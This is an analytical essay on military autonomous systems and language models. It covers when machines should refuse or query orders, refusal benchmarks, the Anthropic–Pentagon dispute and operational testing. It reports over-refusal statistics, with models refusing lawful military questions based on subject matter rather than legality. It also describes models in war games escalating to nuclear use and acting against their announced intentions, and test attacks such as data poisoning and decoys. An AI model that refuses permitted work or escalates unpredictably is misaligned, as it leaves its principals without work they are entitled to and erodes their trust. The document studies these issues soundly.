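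Asking is the best response to most doubts because the machine's doubts will often be mistaken. Suppose, for illustration, that one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that a drone's software flags 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones. It would flag about 21 orders in every 1,000, and fewer than 5 per cent of those flags would be correct. A drone that refused every flagged order would refuse about 21 lawful orders for each unlawful one it stopped. This would be better than obeying every order only if an unlawful attack were more than about 21 times as bad as the loss of a lawful one, which is surely true of a massacre but not of every legal error. If the drone asked about flagged orders instead, the commander would have about 21 short conversations for every 1,000 orders.

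However, if the software flagged 20 per cent of lawful orders, the commander would face about 200 questions and might start approving flagged orders without reading the questions.

A machine can refuse an order without asking when no missing fact could make the order lawful. This is close to the "manifestly unlawful" standard for soldiers. An order to shoot disarmed prisoners is criminal whatever the commander knows, but whether an order to attack a warehouse where stretchers have been seen is lawful depends on what is on the stretchers. Even this narrow rule requires the machine to recognise prisoners, which is easier if the order mentions them than if the machine has to identify them from camera images.

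When no one answers, the machine's default should depend on whether its action can be undone. A vehicle could take a detour without an answer because it can turn back later. A missile strike can't be reversed, so the drone over the warehouse should hold fire, stay in the area if its orders allow and keep trying to reach someone.

Holding fire can be the more dangerous default. If the same drone were defending a field hospital against incoming missiles, waiting could kill the patients. Commanders can record a different default for defensive tasks in advance. They should also reserve "stop and return" for when the machine itself may be faulty, because a machine that returns whenever a legal question arises leaves its unit without support.

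### Should a machine refuse its own commander?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for machines that decline unlawful orders. It concerns "AI agents", which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such agents will be able to do things that would be crimes if a person did them. The article proposes designing them to obey the law, even when breaking it would serve the people they work for.

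Part of the argument comes from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, explains that agency law assumes agents keep their own duty to obey the law. An employer therefore cannot escape the consequences of a crime by having an employee commit it. Replacing the employee with software that has no such duty removes this safeguard.

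The case for machines that refuse illegal orders is especially strong when governments use them. A ruler who wants to massacre protesters needs soldiers willing to shoot, and some soldiers refuse. Machines that obeyed every order would remove this obstacle. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that before governments give AI agents government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

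Critics of machine refusal argue that it usurps the chain of command. A soldier who refuses an order is accountable, and a court-martial can decide who was right, but a machine cannot explain itself to a court in the same way. Its refusal may be the decision of an engineer whom no commander appointed and who never saw the battlefield. An enemy could also exploit predictable refusals, for instance by painting red crosses on rocket stores.

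This objection is much weaker against a ban on manifestly unlawful acts. No commander has the authority to order the killing of prisoners, so a machine that refuses to do it takes no lawful power from the chain of command. The objection becomes stronger as refusals extend to doubtful cases. The law leaves judgments about excessive harm to the people who plan or order an attack, and a machine that refused whenever its estimate differed from theirs would be making the decision for them.

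*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to AI, and that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. The soldier's test is similarly hard to apply because it depends on what a person of ordinary sense would have known. For a machine, an armed force would have to replace this test with a list of forbidden acts and tests of how well the machine recognises them.

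The two sides could agree on a short list of orders the machine must refuse, written by the state and its lawyers, that commanders can read before a mission. The machine would report each refusal to the commander immediately and record it so that investigators could examine it. Whether a commander may override a refusal is harder to settle. An override would let commanders correct the machine's mistakes, but it would also let them force through the orders the list was meant to stop. Requiring a second officer to agree to the override would be a reasonable compromise where there is time.

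### How often language models refuse military requests

Language models already decline many requests, mostly because their developers trained them to avoid helping with violence. Measured refusal rates for military users depend heavily on the questions asked. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put these questions to 31 public models. Software searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then classified the answers that contained one.

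| Model | Refused | Evasive or blank answer | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 7.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 19.3% | 46.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 41.6% | 0.3% | 58.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 14.9% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 83.3% | 0.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 0% | 1.8% |

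DeepSeek R1 had the lowest refusal rate of the 31, and Nova 2 Lite had the highest. The two Grok rows are for the same model, which refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering.

The veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused, so GPT 5.2's 95 per cent refusal rate does not apply to a soldier's ordinary requests. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and wants them never to refuse. A public model has little information to distinguish a soldier asking about explosives from a terrorist, so the same refusal may be right for the public and wrong for an army.

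EdgeRunner adapted a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for military tasks. The original model refused 97.0 per cent of the questions, and the military version refused 96.7 per cent. The extra military training by itself barely changed how often the model refused, so a force that adapts a commercial model may unintentionally inherit its developer's limits.

Models almost never refuse when the questions are about rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent. The researchers had removed violent wording, which probably lowered the rate, but words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seem to have caused some refusals, and one model declined questions about neutrality. DeepSeek R1, the least likely to refuse the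 veterans' questions, refused questions in nine of the twelve subject areas here. A model's overall tendency to refuse is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on a particular task.

The most useful test for a commander is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models had to recommend action in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Refusal rates ranged from 0.7 to 18.4 per cent. The share of recommendations that complied with the law of war ranged from 31 per cent for a small Llama model to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

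In Li and colleagues' results, the three models that refused most also complied most with the law, and the three that refused least complied least. This seems to contradict their conclusion that refusing and complying are "completely decoupled". It doesn't show that refusing makes a model more lawful, since large commercial models may be both more capable and more cautious. But the researchers have good evidence that many refusals had little to do with law. The commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union with comparable violence, so subject matter rather than legality seems to have caused the difference.

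The models that broke the law usually failed to identify that a legal limit applied. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. They did worse when compressed to fit weaker hardware, and the Llama model's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. This is a serious problem for machines that lose contact, when the ability to recognise an unlawful order matters most. A drone far from its operator may have to run a small model on board, which may be the least able to do this. Newer small models may do better. The scores deserve some caution because three of the tested models served as the judges, although they worked from checklists written by military lawyers.

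Refusing an unlawful request is a different skill from answering a lawful one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* reports a 2025 test in which most models refused over 90 per cent of prompts requesting violations of the law of war. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on that test, but a lawful army could not use it. Buyers therefore need to know how often the same model refuses unlawful requests and how often it answers lawful ones, measured on the tasks they plan to give it.

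### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who may set the limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three ways Anthropic limits its language model, Claude. The company trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can intervene during use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had no safeguards that could intervene. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

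Those two exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The dispute was therefore about whether a supplier may restrict how an armed force uses a machine, rather than about a machine that had refused an order.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. The formal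 designation followed on 3 March.

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her ruling struck down the designation made under that law. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that it also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

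On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, applying a broader 2018 law on supply-chain security, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

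On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

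The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, and a company does not. If every supplier could exclude lawful uses, a commander would have to know the terms for each piece of software before giving an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may refuse to do business with the government but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. In combat, such a call could come too late. The appeals court also took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

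Anthropic's strongest argument is that a manufacturer knows what its product cannot yet do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It had stated its limits on both uses openly, had not tried to block particular operations and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. In its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

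The fear of a sudden shutdown is the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once it is deployed, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The appeals court argued more persuasively that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them through training. Testing reduces the risk of unexpected refusals but may not reveal them all. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

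A military can accept Anthropic's argument about reliability more easily than its argument about values. The Pentagon can test whether Claude identifies targets well enough, and a better version might pass. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and testing can't resolve that objection. A company is entitled to act on such values when it decides what to sell, but they give it no authority over soldiers once an operation has begun. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

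The two sides were closer on principle than their public statements suggest. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic did not dispute this. The legal dispute is over whether the government may also label a company a security risk for refusing its terms. If it may, few suppliers will insist on limits of their own. The remaining limits would come from the law and from Pentagon policies that a defense secretary can rewrite, such as the directive on autonomous weapons. The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security had already ruled out letting suppliers disable systems that a mission depends on.

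Other developers have loosened their terms. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its principles in February 2025. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with a "safety layer". Amodei called that layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

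## Testing whether the machine keeps to its rules

Someone has to test whether a machine stays within its limits, no matter who sets them. Under its card, the invented escort jet may shoot at a hostile drone once two independent means have identified the drone, but it needs a person's approval before it attacks a crewed aircraft. Testers need to know how often the jet would break either rule, including in situations the card's writers did not foresee.

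American engineers test a system throughout its development, and the Department of Defense (2025) has a guidebook for testing autonomous systems this way. In operational testing, independent testers examine whether the system works in realistic conditions when its intended users operate it. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) sets the procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must judge a system's effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, for weapons, lethality. They must also consider the department's five ethical principles for AI, which call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People can switch off a governable system, for example, if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

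The manual's procedures do not mention rules of engagement, so each test team has to turn something like the escort's card into test cases on its own. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense act would require autonomous systems to comply with those rules. That would give testers a firmer reason to check that they do.

### From the simulator to the front

Developers train a classifier on one set of examples and check it on others, some of which they share with the testers. The manual also requires an independent test set that the developers never see. This set must not contain any examples from the other sets, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. For the escort, it might include radar tracks from an airliner with a broken transponder, or from a drone that the enemy introduced after training ended. Without such a set,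 testers could not tell whether the classifier recognises drones or has only learned the developers' examples.

Simulators make rare and dangerous situations easy to repeat. A test team can run the attack on the tanker a thousand times, change the weather, cut the radio link and watch what the jet does as its sensors fail. Under the manual, testers combine simulated forces with real equipment and check that the simulator faithfully represents the machine and its surroundings. They also consider what happens when engineers compress the software to fit the hardware on board. Compression can make a model much less lawful, as Li and colleagues found with a small language model.

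Range trials expose the real machine to dust, weather and radio interference. In demonstrations with US Army and Marine Corps units, vehicles from DARPA's RACER project drove themselves across rough terrain without GPS or pre-mapped routes, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). This is good evidence about driving, but an armed version would need separate trials to test whether it holds fire when it should. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns more generally that technical scores may not match performance in operations. It also wants test-safety policies to account for the different risk to human life when a machine has no crew. Testers could then push the escort to failure in ways they would never risk with a piloted jet, although the tanker's crew would still need protection.

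Trials with troops test the people and the machine together. Under the manual, testers should measure whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions its designers expected, and whether they notice odd behaviour in time to prevent harm. For the escort, testers might show the mission commander a misidentified aircraft and time how long they take to withdraw approval. A jet that performs perfectly by itself could still fail this trial if its display doesn't show why it made its choice.

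Testers must also attack the system as an enemy would. The manual lists four techniques: poisoning the data used in training or testing, querying the system to learn how it works, feeding it misleading inputs, and extracting information from it. For example, a test team could fit a harmless target drone with reflectors that give it the radar signature of an enemy type, then check whether the escort's second means of identification reveals the trick.

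Testing continues after the machine enters service. Each programme needs a plan for spotting changes that call for more tests and possibly a new legal review. One such change is data drift, in which the machine's inputs gradually become less like the data it learned from. Testers have to support automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system, return it to an earlier version or put it in a safer mode.

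The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. This leaves a large gap, because the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying to increase a score. The department plans to add both when test methods mature. For now, the manual does not cover the language models that the White House wants national security staff to have without delay, or a machine like the imagined supply vehicle that stayed close to the sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function.

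### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the escort goes through n independent trials, and in each one it has the same probability p of breaking a rule. The chance that it breaks none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can ask how high p could be and still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a violation, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 1 in 100. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would pass without a violation less than one time in twenty.

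| Trials, all without a violation | Violation rate the record supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 95 in 100 |
| 59 | Below 1 in 20 |
| About 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| About 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| About 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

A single successful shot, like the Ghost Bat's at Woomera, proves that the machine can do the task but gives almost no evidence of how often it goes wrong. To support a violation rate below 1 in 100, testers need about 300 trials if there are no violations and about 470 if there is one.

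The true violation rate may be far lower than the limit in the table, but a commander cannot assume so. If 500 aircraft each made one decision a day about whether to fire, a rate of 1 in 100 would produce five violations a day. At 1 in 10,000, there would be one about every 20 days. Yet a test range running ten trials a day would need more than eight years to complete 30,000, and the software would have changed many times by then. Only a simulator can run that many, and its results depend on how accurately it models the world.

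The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the missions to come. A thousand runs of one scenario with slightly different cloud cover provide much less evidence than one run of each of a thousand different scenarios.

A violation rate measured in testing can be wrong when conditions change. Suppose the escort never breaks its rules in clear air but does so in 10 per cent of encounters in fog. If 15 of its 300 trials take place in fog, it has about a one in five chance of completing them all without a violation. Its makers could then claim a rate below 1 in 100, but the real rate would be 1 in 20 at sea if half the encounters there happened in fog.

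Unlike fog, an enemy can look for the escort's weaknesses. An enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it repeatedly, so a failure that was rare in testing could become the usual outcome. Random trials can't protect against this, however many are run, so testers need people who try to deceive the machine. A software update also makes the old record weaker evidence, because the 30,000 trials tested a different version.

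### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in use. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the office in May 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes his complaint that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions". He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

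The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The office's authorised civilian posts, added up by area, fell from 89 to 30 between May and June 2025 and recovered to 45 by January 2026. A letter from lawmakers who oppose the cuts, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the same review but gives the starting figure as 126. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

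Congress provided $336.1 million for operational testing in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the administration has asked Congress for $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

Hegseth has a point about speed, since delaying a defence against drones leaves people unprotected in the meantime. But the services that run most of the tests also want the weapons, and adding testers inside the services would not replace an independent check. The office also approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for systems on its oversight list, so a programme that leaves the list no longer gets that scrutiny. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route to service, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers add that the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by the end of July,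 which leaves the public with less to judge by.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Counting violations is useful only if testers know what qualifies as a violation and how hard the test was. For example, a test in an empty desert shows little about whether a drone will spare civilians. In January 2024 DARPA invited proposals for a way to measure both the ethical difficulty of a situation and a machine's readiness to act in it. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) covers autonomous weapons because they present the most demanding case. It defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel in operations, including the law of war, rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

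In the programme, which builds no weapons, contractors break the Pentagon's five ethical principles into things a computer can measure, generate many versions of a scenario in simulation, and score the software that controls the weapon. DARPA encouraged them to express the results as readiness levels, like the scale engineers have long used to rate how mature a technology is.

DARPA planned to judge the scoring schemes in three ways. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios and systems that a scheme can score. *Repeatability* measures how much small changes in a scenario alter the score. *Compactness* is the smallest number of measurements that preserves 90 per cent of the original coverage. A scheme could do well on all three and still fail to predict how a weapon behaves in combat. DARPA left open the possibility of collecting real sensor data in the second phase to compare with the simulations.

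In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Duality AI, which supplies the simulator, said in a release that one contractor, CoVar, represents scenarios and the commander's intent as graphs of linked facts. Kitware (2024), a software company, won a $3.9 million contract, and its team has published the most detailed results.

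*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) divides the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observable results, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each result has a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on factors such as fog, rain, altitude and time of day. A drone that passes gets the difficulty as its score, adjusted slightly for how well it did. If it fails, it gets no score for that result, and a separate confidence figure, the share of results it passed, goes down.

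The scoring rules have odd effects. An item's easiest factor sets its difficulty, because the researchers reason that a pass proves competence only at that level. In their sample table, spotting a vehicle at noon in the thickest fog would rate only 10, since noon offers the best light. Failing an item can also raise the score. In their worked example, a drone that passes three items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 scores 30 with full confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest item and its score rises to 50, though confidence falls to about 67 per cent, so an officer who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

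Fog and rain also make it harder to see, but DARPA had wanted to study how weapons reason in ethically complex engagements more than how well they detect objects. The team's main experiment came closer to testing this reasoning. In 215 simulated set-ups, a small drone had to find and report targets such as a mobile radar. The set-ups varied in the number of civilians, their distance from the target, the drone's approach and how well the target was hidden.

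The drone classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. This result was perhaps predictable, because their conditions for engaging a target cover how certain the drone is of what it sees but not whether bystanders are nearby. The finding is still valuable, because the drone would have passed a test that counted only completed missions.

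They acknowledge that their method has limits. Breaking principles into measurements takes a great deal of expert labour, and no simulation can establish whether a physical kill switch works. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) offers a way to weigh force protection against proportionality in a simulated weapon's decisions, but it assumes that the weapon can already score both reliably, which is the hardest part for a real weapon.

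### Language models in simulated crises

Since Manual 5000.101 leaves out generative AI, most public evidence about language models comes from researchers' own experiments. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. It varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

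The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other, in 58 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

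These scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the percentages are not error rates. Most importantly for testers, all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but a sound recommendation should not depend on that order. A tester who asked each question once would often record advice that the model would not repeat.

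Time pressure can change a model's behaviour even more. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. Small random accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

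Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won 33 per cent and GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent. No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence, and a few games ended in strategic nuclear attack. The reversal rests on only four to eight games per model in each condition, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Even so, a buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would not have seen how it played under a deadline.

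The 2024 experiments that first drew attention to this problem used older models. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues found that models escalated suddenly and unpredictably in games between invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The newer studies suggest that better models are still inconsistent.

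### Tests on the law of war

Experiments on the law of war have clearer standards for a correct answer. In the test by Li and colleagues based on disguised historical conflicts, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short in about 11 of the 136 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 85 per cent and a large Qwen model in 79 per cent. Across all the models, the violations broke down as follows:

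| Type of violation | Share of all violations |
|---|---|
| Disproportionate force | 38% |
| Attack on a protected site | 27% |
| Indiscriminate targeting of civilians | 19% |
| Restricted weapon | 11% |
| Other | 5% |

The strongest models mostly avoided obvious crimes but sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several military objectives. Proportionality is also the hardest duty to write as a rule. A good score on plainly criminal requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle harder cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that models' high refusal rates on such requests are fragile and may not hold up in longer exchanges or under deliberate manipulation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) accordingly treats respect for legal targeting rules and tolerance of civilian harm as separate questions.

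Johns and colleagues are similarly careful not to treat a high score on their multiple-choice test of military rules as proof that a model is ready to act autonomously, because the test leaves out long-term planning, deception and broken communications. They suggest using such tests to screen models before purchase and to train small checking models that flag violations in a larger model's plans. These checking models would need thorough testing too, because small models made the most basic legal mistakes in Li and colleagues' results.

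### Testing machines in groups

Most of these experiments test one model at a time, but armed forces plan to use machines in groups, and a group may behave in ways that no single machine does. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to consider the combined results of all the models within a single system and to describe any emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected patterns that arise when simple components interact. Similar patterns could arise among aircraft that share information.

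Suppose language-model agents plan the missions of several escorts and read each other's messages. If one escort ignores its patrol boundary without consequence, the other agents might start to treat the boundary as flexible. A drone that receives only sensor data has no obvious way to copy a teammate's decision, though it could still receive a false track. A separate governor that blocked forbidden shots would limit the damage from copying, but it would do little about a false track because the governor would rely on the same data.

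Trials with civilian machines can answer only part of this question. Hepworth and colleagues say that methods of searching for survivors, for example, transfer to military use with little change, but experience with surgical robots does not, because the robots would have to cope with unreliable communications in a military hospital. Findings about how machines coordinate probably do not transfer well either, since an enemy will try to jam the links between the machines.

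If machines influence one another, testers should not count an exercise with 100 of them as 100 independent trials. They may also learn little about the group from testing each machine alone, even if every machine has a perfect record. They could make one simulated drone fire outside its permitted area, let the mission software count the hit as a success, and see how many others follow. They could then repeat the exercise with one agent responsible for checking the boundary.

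## Preparing people to trust the machine the right amount

Tests can establish how often a machine makes mistakes, but the people who work with it still have to decide whether to act on each alert. A mission commander who believes every alert from the escort jet may fire missiles at weather balloons, but the jet is of little use if the commander ignores all its alerts. Armed forces therefore need to teach people when to rely on a machine as well as how to operate it.

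### What the right amount is

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something at some risk. A soldier who walks across a field that a robot has just cleared of mines trusts the robot in this sense, whatever the soldier might answer in a survey. Much of the research on automation uses a slightly different definition by John Lee and Katrina See. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes trust under their definition as an attitude that a system will help achieve an operator's goals in an uncertain or vulnerable situation. The difference matters when reading the studies because questionnaires measure attitudes, while experiments often measure what people do.

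Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the machine performs in the current conditions. *Undertrust* leaves a capable machine unused, and *overtrust* leads people to rely on a machine for things it cannot do. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most programmes instead tried to build trust into the machine, for example by making it more reliable or easier to understand.

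Suppose an operator working alone identifies 75 per cent of targets correctly. The software is right 90 per cent of the time in clear air but 60 per cent in fog, and half the targets appear in fog.

| What the operator does | Correct in clear air | Correct in fog | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the software's answer | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never accepts it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
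| Accepts it only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

An operator who always trusts the software does no better than one who never does. The team gains only when the operator knows about the fog. High trust ratings in a survey therefore don't show that operators trust the software the right amount, and a training course that only raises trust may not help the team.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automation, accepting its output instead of looking and thinking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert sounded. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to favour one's own judgment over a machine's output despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn et al. give the example of the American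 cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what they describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

The harm that misplaced trust can do depends on the machine's job. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, argues that the risks grow as armed forces move from software that sorts data to autonomous vehicles, and then to software that helps commanders decide. These systems also build on each other. A commander who accepts a plan from a decision aid also relies on the software that processed the sensor data behind it, and may never have seen that software or its test results.

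### Performance trust and moral trust

Trusting a machine can mean several things. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied the words people use about trust and sorted them into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Reliability and capability make up *performance trust*, while sincerity and ethics make up *moral trust*. People usually care more about performance when they judge machines, and about both when they judge each other.

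In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) applies the distinction to weapons. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles and guide missiles into them almost every time, but take no account of civilians nearby. It would deserve performance trust but not moral trust, because the law of war sometimes requires an attacker to hold fire even when a hit is certain. Another system might strike less often because its designers made it hold back near civilians, and a trial that counted only hits would rank it lower. The small drone in the REBAR experiment had a fault similar to the first system's. It classified vehicles well but often marked targets close to bystanders.

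Trust also depends on the mission. Wood points out that peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a unit fighting another army would trust the same drone because it kills enemies reliably.

Wood concedes that calling a machine ethical or sincere is awkward. A crew that trusts a weapon to hold fire near civilians is trusting the people who set its limits and the evidence that it keeps to them, since the weapon itself has no concern for civilians. That makes moral trust easier to teach, because instructors can give the crew separate records of how often the weapon hits its target and how often it fires when it should have held back.

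### Who follows bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

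In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. People with a little knowledge may feel they understand AI without knowing where it fails.

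The curve measures how often people changed their minds, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Its upper end is also uncertain because very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. If the pattern holds for soldiers, though, a short introductory course could make them more prone to automation bias than no course. This experiment compared different people, so confirming that effect would require testing the same soldiers before and after the course.

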